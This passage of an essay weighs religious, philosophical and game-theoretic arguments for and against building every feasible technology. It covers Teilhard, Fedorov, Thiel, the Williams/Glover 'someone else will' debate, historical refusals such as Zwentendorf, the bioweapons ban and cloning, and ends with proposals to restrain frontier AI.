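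A person can accept any of the four arguments without believing in God, though Jonas was not sure how well restraint would work without religion. He told an audience of religion scholars in 1972 that awe of the sacred has one great advantage over fear, because people who feel it can rule out an act without calculating its remote consequences. But he thought that people could no longer rely on religion for this, and that ethics had to rest on reason. Critics objected that he derived a duty from the mere fact that human beings exist. According to the journal Philosophy World Democracy, he answered that the modern separation of existence from value is itself a metaphysical theory, and that people may construct a different one. This answer allows for his first premise but does not prove it. Someone who believes that God made human beings and called them good has a readier reason to accept it.

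The arguments also differ in how much they depend on what other people do. Relinquishment may achieve very little if many laboratories continue after a few stop. But a scientist who follows Ramsey's rule has avoided wronging a child, even if a clinic elsewhere later clones one.

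## Religious arguments for building what can be built

Half a century before Joy, some people said that the physicists who had just made the atomic bomb work should have destroyed what they had found. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, dismissed this view. In September 1946 he wrote in the Jesuit journal *Études* that people had a duty to go on. Several other religious thinkers have argued, for quite different reasons, that holding back can be the greater fault.

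### Teilhard on the bomb

Teilhard's essay appears in English in *The Future of Mankind* (Teilhard de Chardin, 1959). In consecutive sentences, he wrote that it was "every man's duty" to pursue the forces of knowledge and action "to their uttermost end", and that nothing on earth could restrain human thought from a course it had begun.

The two claims are hard to reconcile, because there is little point in telling people to do what nobody can prevent. The next essay in the book, "Faith in Peace", offers a way to reconcile them. Teilhard thought that individuals could to some extent resist the direction life was moving, although humanity as a whole could not. On this view, a physicist can refuse to do her part, and so fail in her duty, even though others will finish the work.

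This view rested on his belief that evolution had been producing ever more consciousness, and that human beings now had to continue the process deliberately. In an earlier essay he wrote that, to be faithful to life, "we must know more and still more". He thought the bomb had shown how this could be done. People had used fire and steam to harness forces already loose in the world, but the physicists had opened up matter itself. By working together, they had done in three years what isolated researchers might not have managed in a century. He expected science to go on to create living matter and control heredity.

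Teilhard declined to discuss whether releasing atomic energy was moral, and left its control to "worldly technicians", provided that they tackled the problem internationally. But he predicted that the bomb would end war, because the weapons were too destructive to use and people pursuing a common goal would begin to love one another. He even thought that the American nuclear tests at Bikini, a Pacific atoll, were a sign that humanity would be at peace.

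Teilhard's first reason has held up fairly well so far, since the nuclear powers have avoided another world war, but his second has not. The United States and the Soviet Union each organised thousands of scientists in the way he admired, but the wish to stay ahead of the other side did much to unite them. His account of what the bomb did for humanity also omits the 167 islanders whom the US Navy moved off Bikini before the tests. An attempt to resettle the atoll in the 1970s failed because of radiation.

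Taken literally, Teilhard's duty has the same problem as Ozbekhan's slogan, because no laboratory can pursue everything to the end. Teilhard himself suggested the beginnings of a better rule when he closed the essay by saying that humanity would have to choose between a spirit of force, which seeks possession, and a Christian spirit of service. If research ought to serve, the duty does not extend to work that only increases someone's power to dominate.

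### Fedorov's common task

Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian and Orthodox Christian who died in 1903, wanted science to serve a single purpose, which he called "the common task". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov*, he meant physically raising all the dead. He reasoned that people die because they neglect a God-given duty to regulate nature, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Fëdorov, Nikolai Fëdorovich*.

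Dobieszewski explains that Fedorov, who did not think he was replacing God, used one Russian word for a resurrection that God brings about for people and another for a raising of the dead "accomplished by God through man". Fedorov thought the living owe the dead this second kind. Chepurin and Dubilet (2023), in *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons*, stress that the duty is collective. A generation that made only itself immortal would fail in this duty, and Fedorov thought such selective immortality could not be achieved anyway. He wrote, in a passage translated in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Nikolai Fyodorov on Resurrection*, that for the living "immortality is impossible without the resurrection of the dead".

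This duty is very demanding, but it differs from the duty claim because raising the dead was impossible in Fedorov's time and still is. He argued that people ought to do it and must therefore learn how. Ozbekhan recommended the same order, choosing the end before the means. Fedorov accordingly disapproved of much of what factories could already make, because he thought it served vanity. He wanted armies to work against drought instead of fighting one another.

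The usual rule that nobody has a duty to do the impossible counts against Fedorov if nothing remains from which anyone could rebuild a dead person. He could reply that people must at least find out whether anything does. But that search has no obvious end, and a laboratory working on it is not helping people who are ill now. Jonas worried that abolishing death would mean an end to having children. That would not have moved Fedorov, who expected people to resurrect their parents instead of having children, though most parents would probably think this a poor exchange.

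Many Christians also object that resurrection is God's gift and not something for engineers to attempt. Fedorov had a fair answer, since the same Christians believe that God heals through doctors and don't ask doctors to stand aside. A believer who thanks God for antibiotics therefore needs a better objection to a medical project than that it fights death, though this doesn't show that the common task is possible or worth doing.

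### Playing God

The American Lutheran theologian Philip Hefner described human beings as "created co-creators" in *The Human Factor* (1993). They are created because they depend on God and on the long evolution that produced them, and co-creators because God made them free to shape what comes next. Hefner took this freedom to be part of what Genesis means by the image of God. On this view, an engineer designing a bridge is fulfilling part of the human purpose. Hefner's account contrasts with that of critics who accuse genetic engineers of "playing God", by which they usually mean that some things are not for human beings to make or change.

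Ted Peters, another American Lutheran, examined the charge of "playing God" in *Playing God?* (1997), a book about genetics. He found that people used the phrase for learning nature's deepest secrets, for making life-and-death decisions in hospitals, and for altering life or the course of evolution. People who use it against genetic engineering mostly mean the last of these, and Peters thought they were treating DNA as sacred, whereas Christians believe that only God is sacred. He also held that God has not finished creating, so the way things are now is no reliable guide to how they should be. He still warned against pride and wanted scientists to be prudent.

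Ellul accused people of idolatry for revering technique. Peters brings the same charge against people who think nature untouchable, because they too give a created thing the reverence that belongs to God. His argument succeeds against anyone whose only objection is that people should not meddle with nature. An opponent of cloning therefore has to name a specific wrong, as Ramsey did when he pointed to the danger to the child.

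Stanley Hauerwas, an American Methodist theologian, attacked an earlier version of Hefner's idea in 1983, in a response to Pope John Paul II's encyclical on work. He thought the good news in Genesis was that God had completed his creation and did not need people to perfect it. People could then do honest and useful work without having to think of it as sharing in God's creating.

Even if Hefner is right, a call to create does not cover every creation. Let Mx mean that people make x. The most that the call supports is:

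O(∃x Mx), a duty to make something.

The duty claim needs much more:

◇Mx → O(Mx), for every x, a duty to make each thing that people can make.

A duty to build is not a duty to build everything that can be built, just as a duty to give to charity is not a duty to give to every charity. Hefner never said that it was. He thought the purpose of human freedom was to bring about a future that is wholesome for the nature that produced us, so his argument does not support building a factory that poisons a river. Like van Melsen's, his argument supports the permission claim only conditionally, and "wholesome" is nearly as vague as "the unfolding of humanity". The Genesis story offers a little more guidance, since God looks at what he has made before calling it good and stops working on the seventh day.

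### The buried talent

In one of Jesus's parables, a master entrusts three servants with money while he is away. He gives them five talents, two talents and one talent, each worth many years of a labourer's wages. The first two servants trade with their money and double it. The third is afraid, buries his talent and gives it back intact, and the master calls him wicked and lazy. In the same chapter of Matthew, the king at the last judgment condemns people for omissions such as failing to feed the hungry and visit the sick.

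Christians have long concluded that people can sin by omission. Jewish law is even more direct about medicine. The *Shulchan Aruch*, a sixteenth-century code by Joseph Karo, treats healing as a religious duty and says that a doctor who withholds treatment sheds blood. Applied to technology, the argument is:

1. People ought to save others when they can do so without wronging anyone or giving up too much.
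2. A certain technology would save lives.
3. Those who refuse or delay it leave people to die whom they could have saved.
4. So unless they have a good enough reason, they do wrong.

Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist who invests in AI, made a secular version of this argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which repeats "we believe" throughout, like a creed. He wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths "a form of murder".

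Murder is the wrong word, because a murderer intends someone's death. But letting someone die can be nearly as bad as killing them, as when a surgeon withholds the only antidote from a poisoned patient because he dislikes her. A chemist who studies dyes when she could have studied cancer has not done anything nearly that bad, although someone may die without the drug she would have found. She doesn't know that she would have found it, others may look for it, and no particular patient has a claim on her work. If her choice were murder, Andreessen would also be guilty of it whenever he invested in software that could not save a life.

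A government that forbids another chemist to look for the drug is preventing help rather than failing to give it. Like a person who holds back a lifeguard, it needs a very good reason. So the argument from omission, like the default claim, is much stronger against banning a cure than against declining to work on one.

Sometimes there is a reason not to act. The English philosopher Philippa Foot imagined rescuers driving to save several people from drowning, who find a man trapped on the only road. She thought they may not drive over him, however many people are waiting. Karo's code has a similar limit. In one passage, a doctor who withholds treatment is guilty of shedding blood, and so is anyone who practises without enough skill.

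Delay can also save more people than it costs. Suppose that a new drug would save 10,000 lives a year, and that two years of testing would reveal any hidden defect. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a defect that would kill 300,000 people before doctors traced it, the expected figures are:

- lives lost by waiting: 0.9 × 20,000 = 18,000
- lives lost by releasing the drug at once: 0.1 × 300,000 = 30,000

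Waiting is better if the chance of a defect is above about 6 per cent. At 5 per cent, waiting loses 19,000 lives and saves 15,000, so the regulator should release the drug. Andreessen counted only the harm done by waiting. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the American drug agency, refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. Elsewhere the drug harmed thousands of babies before doctors understood why.

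None of the servants in the parable loses the money, so the parable doesn't cover ventures that might ruin the whole household. The master condemns a servant who was so afraid of loss that he did nothing useful, which is a fair warning to anyone who would apply Jonas's preference for the bad forecast to every small decision.

With those limits, the argument supports the default claim for cures. Anyone who would keep a cure from people who need it must justify this to them, and "we should respect nature" is not an adequate reply to a dying patient. But the patient's need creates this burden, and feasibility matters only because nobody can use a cure that does not exist. A company that has found a way to make a game more addictive cannot use the duty to heal to justify doing so.

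### Thiel and the promise of safety

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and of the data-analysis company Palantir, accepts much of what people fear about technology but thinks the fear itself is dangerous. In a 2015 essay quoted in the Public Intellectuals Project's *Godly Capitalism and The Movement to Order*, he defended technology on religious grounds, writing that in the Judeo-Western view chaos and nature "can and will be mastered". In *Apocalypse Now* (2024), a Hoover Institution interview, he argued that nuclear weapons and AI have apocalyptic potential.

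In September 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the figure who in Christian tradition deceives and rules the world before Christ returns. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports from recordings that he described the Antichrist of this century as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and two writers on the dangers of AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, as the Antichrist's "legionnaires". His argument runs roughly as follows:

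1. Modern technology could destroy the world.
2. Someone who talks constantly about this danger can win power by promising "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians.
3. Stopping dangerous science everywhere would take a world government, which would have no rivals and from which nobody could escape.
4. The Antichrist could use that government to rule everyone.
5. So people should resist the demand for it.

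*EA as Antichrist*, a summary on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), reports that Thiel also expects the global state to stagnate and considers AI the only promising technology for avoiding this. These views bring his warning close to a duty to build AI, whereas the rest of his argument supports only the default claim, since it puts the burden on those who favor restraint.

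Thiel repeated the lectures in Paris and Rome in early 2026 and then in Nashville, where he criticized the pope. Tuddenham (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, citing recordings that Politico obtained, that Thiel accused Leo of taking up AI to distract from the Church's sexual abuse scandals. She also notes that the heads of several AI companies had by then backed a call to slow down. Thiel's guess about the pope's motives does not refute the encyclical, which could be right whatever led Leo to write it.

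Thiel's critics have sometimes made the same mistake. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, observes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him. Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, a Baptist news analysis, turns the accusation on Thiel, citing his wealth, his influence and technology that helps the state watch its citizens. Thiel's interests as an investor are a good reason to check his premises, but they don't show that he is wrong about tyranny.

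Several theologians and clergy have objected to the argument. Paolo Benanti, a priest who advised Pope Francis on AI, compared the Rome lectures to a "theological regime change", according to e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (2026). Yuin Labs' *Termites* reports a complaint by the Jesuit Antonio Spadaro that Thiel treats any attempt to regulate AI or slow technology as preparation for the Antichrist's reign. In Evangelicals Now's *The Antichrist?* (2026), the Italian evangelical Leonardo de Chirico describes Thiel as an aspiring leader of a movement that mixes end-times beliefs with "post-democratic and plutocratic political narratives".

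Thiel's sources also support him less than he suggests. Paul was describing people who say "peace and safety" just before disaster overtakes them, which fits people who deny a danger at least as well as those who warn of one. Thiel also relies on a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, an admirer of Fedorov, in which the Antichrist wins the world over as a benefactor and a man of peace. But Solovyov's Antichrist has no wish to stop science, because he rules with the help of a magician who has mastered Western science and can bring fire down from the sky.

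In July 2026 Thiel and Sam Wolfe drew on Benedict XVI in *The Pope and the Antichrist*, published in First Things. The essay collects Benedict's scattered remarks on the Antichrist and suggests that he suspected his former colleague Hans Küng, a Swiss theologian who wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethic. It mentions AI only as one of the dangers young people fear, and does not discuss regulating it. Farrow, in *Corrupting the Katechon*, rejects the essay's opening claim that nobody else is talking about the Antichrist. The Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) argues that Thiel misunderstands Benedict. Thiel and Wolfe also leave out Benedict's call in *Caritas in Veritate* for a "true world political authority", which is awkward for them. That authority would have to obey the law and respect subsidiarity, so Benedict evidently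 thought that power above the nations could be accountable.

Teilhard also wanted such a structure, for the sake of atomic energy. Thiel is right to be more nervous about it. Bostrom has discussed worldwide surveillance as one possible protection against weapons that anyone could make. He is not an enemy of all science, since he has also said that never developing superintelligence would be a tragedy. A permanent world tyranny would be one of the irreversible losses that Jonas told people never to risk. Anyone who accepts his argument about dangerous machines should take the same care over the institutions meant to control them.

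But the fear of a tyrant who imposes restraint is a reason to oppose only restraint that nobody can challenge or undo. An Amish district does not create a world state by giving up credit cards, and the United States did not create one by renouncing biological weapons. Even worldwide limits need not create one. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has joined, each government enforces the rules at home, and any government may withdraw after giving notice.

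Thiel's warning applies most strongly to a ban that a single hidden workshop could defeat. Inspectors would need wide powers, and governments would be reluctant to let anyone leave. People proposing such a ban should have to say who can dismiss the inspectors, which courts can overrule them, and when their powers expire.

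## If we do not, someone else will

Even honest people have a reason to ignore a ban that one hidden workshop can defeat. If someone will build the technology anyway, a scientist who refuses to work on it loses a salary and apparently prevents nothing, and a country that refuses may fall behind a rival. This reasoning is an excuse for the scientist and a calculation for the country, but both assume that the technology is inevitable.

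### George and the weapons laboratory

The English philosopher Bernard Williams published the best-known test of the excuse in 1973. In the version given in the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that he isn't keen on it either, but that George's refusal will not eliminate the job or the laboratory. Williams added that the job would otherwise go to someone without scruples, who would probably speed up the research.

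Utilitarians judge acts only by how much good or harm results, so Williams thought they would have to tell George to accept the job, and he thought this answer was wrong. According to Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), he objected that utilitarianism holds people responsible for what others do, and that nobody can think like a utilitarian and keep their integrity. If George must take the job to keep a worse chemist out of it, other people's bad projects will determine what he does with his life.

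Jonathan Glover, who taught philosophy at Oxford, thought consequences should decide such cases, but he did not think the excuse usually worked. *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), the Polish translation of a 1975 paper, begins with a scientist in nearly George's position, who says truthfully that someone else will do the work if he does not. Glover pointed out that somebody will always agree to be a hired killer or a police torturer, so if the argument is sound, hardly any wicked job is wrong to take.

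Glover answered by counting the consequences more carefully. A scientist who turns down a weapons research job can look for useful work instead, whereas the other applicants probably weren't choosing jobs for their usefulness. His refusal may make such research slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and deliberately works slowly, he will have to deceive his employer for years, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

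Some invented figures show how this changes the sum. Suppose that the research does 8 units of harm a year if George does it half-heartedly, and 10 if an eager rival does it. If George takes the job, the rival finds other work and does 1 unit of good there. Let x be the good that George would do in another job. The totals are:

- George accepts: −8 + 1 = −7
- George refuses: −10 + x

Refusing is better if x is more than 3. In Williams's story x is close to zero, because George can hardly find a job. But a chemist with several offers might easily do more than 3 units of good elsewhere, so "someone else will" is not enough reason to take the job, even for a person who cares only about results.

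Glover admitted that the consequences can favour taking the job, as when an obscure scientist has a large family and no other prospects. Some people would still tell him to refuse. Glover named their view after Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Ellul, who wanted people to do what was good without asking whether it was efficient, would have agreed.

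Glover was not persuaded. He thought people who keep their own hands clean while others suffer for it care too much about their own virtue. He recalled Dostoevsky's story of a wicked old woman whom an angel begins to pull out of a lake of fire with an onion she had once given to a beggar. When other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them away, saying the onion is hers, and it breaks. Glover was discussing another of Williams's cases, in which a traveller can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth. The charge of self-indulgence is much fairer there than in George's case. George's refusal harms strangers only to the extent that his rival would pursue the work more zealously than he would, though his children also suffer for it.

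Catholic moral theologians take a position between these two. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the opinion that a servant who knowingly helped his master climb through a window to rape a girl committed no mortal sin if he acted for fear of losing his job. Later theologians allowed people to contribute to a wrong they did not intend if they had a serious enough reason, and required a more serious one when the wrongdoer could not manage without them. On this view, being replaceable counts in a helper's favour but does not excuse everything. It would probably not excuse George if the research is wrong in itself, because he would be doing the research, not just helping with it.

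An essay from the Cosmos Institute uses the name "technocalvinism" for the belief that technological development is preordained and therefore nobody is to blame for advancing it. The name is unfair to Calvin, who taught that God had decided in advance who would be saved but still held sinners guilty of what they willingly did.

### Taking a place or adding one

The excuse depends on George merely replacing someone else who would have taken the job. But a person who joins a field often adds to the work being done. If a tenth laboratory starts studying a dangerous virus, the other nine do not close, and the tenth brings its own chance of an accident.

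Glover also had an example that applies to the objection that one more laboratory makes too small a difference to matter. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one person's meal. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl, a loss too small for any villager to notice. The bandits leave thinking that none of them has harmed anyone, but each bowl held a hundred beans, so the villagers have again lost all their food. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which is one whole lunch. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that speeds up a dangerous field by 1 per cent is responsible for its share of the danger, even if nobody could detect the effect.

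Glover still had to allow exceptions where a person really is replaceable and the side effects favour going ahead. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains that if people generally believed in such exceptions, they would use bad arguments of this kind to justify terrible behaviour. Glover's answer to this problem was that a morality can consistently require people to keep some of its exceptions quiet. That may work for one scientist's private decision, but professions and churches have to teach their rules openly. They would have good reason to teach that "someone else will" is no excuse, even though it occasionally is one.

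### Two developers

A company or government has rivals who respond to what it does. Suppose two developers could each build a dangerous technology. Each can race or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below measure how good each outcome is for the two developers, with the first developer's number given first.

Table A

| | Second developer holds | Second developer races |
|---|---|---|
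| **First developer holds** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First developer races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In Table A, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. A developer that races gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

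Trust does not help in Table A, because a developer gains by racing even when it is certain that its rival will hold. The payoffs have to change. A treaty could change them enough if anyone who raced were sure to receive a penalty of more than 1 unit. With a penalty of 1.5, racing brings 1.5 instead of 3 against a rival that holds, and -0.5 instead of 1 against a rival that races, so holding is the better choice whatever the rival does.

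If the technology also endangers whoever has it, as a virus with no vaccine would, then winning the race is worse than nobody building it.

Table B

| | Second developer holds | Second developer races |
|---|---|---|
| **First developer holds** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **First developer races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here the better choice depends on what the other developer will do. Let p be the probability that the other holds. The expected payoffs are:

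- holding: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p
- racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Holding is better when 1 + 3p > 2 + p, which simplifies to p > 1/2. So a developer should hold if it thinks the other is more likely than not to hold. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who need one another to catch a deer but can each catch a hare alone.

In Table B, belief in the inevitability claim can help make it true. Suppose each developer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other will hold. Holding is then worth 2.8 and racing 2.6, so both hold, and each gets 4. Then books and speeches convince both that nobody can stop the technology, and each lowers its estimate to 40 per cent. Holding is now worth 2.2 and racing 2.4, so both race, and each gets 2. They will probably conclude that the speakers were right, although nothing about the technology has changed. The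 historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen made the general point in a line quoted at the start of Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026). Technology might not determine history, they wrote, but when powerful people think it does, their belief "has real consequences".

Encouraging talk is not always enough to prevent a race, though. The threshold of one half depends on these particular payoffs. If holding while the other races would be a disaster, worth −3 instead of 1, then holding is the better choice only when p is above five sixths. It is also harder to trust many rivals than one. If ten other developers each had a 90 per cent chance of holding, independently, the chance that all ten would hold is only about 35 per cent.

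The two developers may also disagree about which table describes their situation. A developer that thinks the winner would be safe has the payoffs in Table A and will race. If its rival has the payoffs in Table B and knows the first will race, the rival does best to race too. Persuading a competitor that the technology would endanger whoever owns it may therefore do as much good as promising to hold back.

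### Bostrom's conjecture

Some people think that rivals will eventually build everything, whatever anyone does now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Thiel denounced, put this idea more carefully than Gabor's law does. His technological completion conjecture, proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them.

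Bostrom's conjecture concerns capabilities rather than particular devices, so people could reach the same capability by another route or much later. He reasoned that general progress in knowledge and instruments makes neglected lines of research easier, until even a tiny effort is enough. He said the conjecture could be false in two ways. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach even with unlimited time, or people might be able to reach one but never do so, even though research continued elsewhere.

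*Are technologies inevitable* makes the second exception more plausible. It argues that people can combine existing technologies in so many ways that they try only some of them, and that an early lead, often gained by luck, tends to grow. But it also considers the opposite view, that the useful possibilities may be few and that inventors can reach them by many paths, which would favour Bostrom.

Even if the conjecture is true, it is a weak argument against restraint. Bostrom noted that people can obtain a capability without using it, and that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and the laws in force when they do. Someone who accepts the conjecture can still want a vaccine to be developed before the virus. Nor does George have a reason to do the work now just because another chemist may do it in fifty years.

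Like Gabor's law, the conjecture has no deadline. The practical objection to restraint depends on the stronger prediction that someone will do something soon after it becomes feasible.

### Refusals since the 1960s

Austria finished a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, and never switched it on. Building began in 1972, and the 692-megawatt plant cost about 5.2 billion schillings. In a referendum on 5 November 1978, 1,606,777 people voted against nuclear power and 1,576,709 voted for it, a margin of about 30,000. The House of Austrian History's *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant* reports that the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, had hinted he might resign if he lost. This made his opponents campaign harder, so some of the no votes were probably votes against him. Parliament banned nuclear power that December. Kreisky and his successors kept looking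 for ways to start the plant until the Chernobyl disaster in 1986.

Austria had already paid for a working nuclear plant and still declined to use it. This did not stop anyone else from building reactors. A coal-fired station later went up nearby to use the existing power lines, which shows that refusing a technology may only replace one harm with another.

Biological weapons are a harder case, because somebody else went ahead. President Nixon renounced them on 25 November 1969. The Red Cross overview *The Biological Weapons Convention* says that the United States decided to destroy its stockpile whether or not other countries agreed to do the same, and that this helped the treaty negotiations. According to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, Nixon signed the convention on 10 April 1972 and it took effect on 26 March 1975.

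The Soviet Union also signed the convention, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention had no inspectors who could have discovered the programme, and the Soviets hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian drug and biotechnology enterprises. *Nuclear blindness* estimates that Biopreparat cost at least 1.5 billion roubles in its first fifteen years, and that the defence ministry's own sites employed another 15,000 people. At least nine sites could each produce hundreds of tons of agents such as plague, anthrax and smallpox. Ken Alibek, a doctor who helped direct the programme, later described it in a memoir. A review of the memoir in the New York Review of Books put the workforce in the tens of thousands.

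The Americans may still have been right to stop. They had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and a stock of anthrax would not have protected them from Soviet smallpox. Holding back may have been their best choice whatever the Soviet Union did, which is not true in either table. But that means they gave up relatively little. Susan Wright, a historian of science, noted that Nixon's decision could be seen as a compromise that gave up the weapons with "the least military utility" while keeping tear gas and herbicides for Vietnam. The convention still has no inspectors, and NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) says it faces "a defining test" as biology advances.

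Biologists once held back from research without a treaty, though for a much shorter time. In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared, among other things, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, competing laboratories complied. They expected to start again, and the pause lasted only a few months. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. By 1978 researchers had made bacteria produce human insulin.

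Human reproductive cloning is the best evidence against the inevitability claim. Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in 1996. Thirty years later, nobody has credibly reported a cloned child, although it would take only one clinic to prove the prediction right. Law explains only part of this, because the United States Congress has never banned the practice. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so anyone trying this with people would have had to expect many failures. Infertile couples also have other ways to have a child, and few of them want a copy of an adult.

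One scientist, He Jiankui, did break the consensus against editing the genes of embryos, and three edited children had been born by the time a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years in 2019. China later made such work a specific crime. No further births are publicly known, but in 2025 several American start-ups were raising money to develop embryo editing, so other scientists may not hold back much longer. Parents who carry a serious inherited disease have a stronger reason to want editing than anybody has to want cloning, although many of them can already have their embryos tested instead.

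Scientists warned against making mirror bacteria in December 2024, before anyone could make them. They thought it would take at least another ten years and a great deal of money. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. As of late 2026, nobody is known to have made a mirror bacterium, but no treaty forbids it. A UNESCO advisory committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium, while biologists still disagree about which earlier steps should be off limits. Two years of restraint is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of what people will do once they can make mirror bacteria.

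### Counting what people did not build

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas believes that people underestimate how often others have refused a technology. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) argues that people remember new weapons and failed treaties but seldom hear of machines that were never built. When they do hear of a cancelled project, they tend to assume it would never have worked. His examples of refusal include a bomb proposed by Edward Teller that would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Governments also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered.

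Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases and says that many need much more study. Some probably do not belong with the others. He attributes the decline of early electric cars in America partly to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine, but the electric cars' batteries also gave them a short range. English inventors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed the mills.

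The abandoned nuclear programmes show that not every country able to build a bomb will do so. But the claim that a technology is inevitable requires only that someone build it, and nine countries have nuclear weapons. Only cases in which nobody went ahead, such as cloning and Teller's giant bomb, count directly against that claim.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a stricter test. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have gained substantial value from a technology but declined because of harm that would not have fallen directly on them. It therefore leaves out projects that people dropped merely because they were expensive. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* reports three cases that the group has investigated:

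- Geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate. The group puts its value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held back the necessary experiments.
- Nuclear power in some countries, worth $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Local protests grew into national movements, and accidents strengthened them.
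- Vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. The group estimates that doing without them during the Covid-19 pandemic cost $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1,000,000 lives.

These rough figures suggest that people sometimes give up very large benefits, but they do not show that anyone resisted an equally large private temptation. A country that cooled the planet would bear the cost and the blame while everyone shared the benefit, so it has much less reason to act than a figure in the trillions suggests. Nor does the list show that restraint is wise. Review boards get the blame when a volunteer dies in a trial, but not when patients die waiting for a vaccine. If the estimate is even roughly right, their caution did enormous harm.

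Many refusals were also temporary or followed a disaster. The scientific taboo on discussing geoengineering broke down in 2006, according to AI Impacts. Chernobyl ended the attempts to start the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, and Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011. People might not get a second chance after the release of something like a mirror bacterium.

### When refusals last

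The more successful refusals share several features, though none has all of them. People usually had a substitute. Austrians could get their electricity from rivers and coal, and the American government could rely on nuclear weapons. The limit was easy to state, such as not starting the reactor or not implanting a cloned embryo. Someone also had the power to say no, whether voters, a president or research funders. It helped when the danger fell partly on whoever went ahead, as in Table B.

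Oppenheimer's committee failed to stop the hydrogen bomb in 1949 although it had some of these advantages. Only a few governments could have built the weapon, and a ban on testing it would have been a clear rule that other countries could have checked. But American leaders feared the Soviet Union would get it first, and many of them did not think their existing atomic bombs were an adequate substitute. The comparison suggests that a clear rule and a small number of builders are not enough when each side expects to lose badly by holding back alone.

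Being able to check on rivals matters most when a government gives up a decisive weapon, because it needs to know whether they have done the same. Austria could refuse a reactor without knowing what its neighbours were doing, and the Americans could give up anthrax without trusting Moscow, because neither was giving up a decisive weapon. The biological weapons treaty gave nobody a way to check.

Maas adds that a project is easier to refuse when it is far from completion, its reward is uncertain and it has no profitable uses along the way, or when a single institution controls the work. Mirror bacteria fit most of this description, because they would need years of expensive research, and chemists can make useful mirror molecules without them. He thinks AI fits it much less well.

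## Does the case for restraint apply to frontier AI?

Maas doubts whether people could refuse AI. Whether they should is a separate question, and it depends on the kind of AI, since hardly anyone wants to ban software that filters spam or helps a doctor read an X-ray.

The dispute is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. Some developers hope this work will lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. One likely route is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In an essay that Lockwood excerpts, he wrote that the point at which one generation of AI "autonomously builds the next" might be only one or two years away.

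People have proposed declining at least four things:

- particular uses of AI, such as lethal autonomous weapons
- full recursive self-improvement, in which no person needs to take part in the research
- superintelligence, however developers reach it
- the training of any model more capable than the present ones, usually for a limited time

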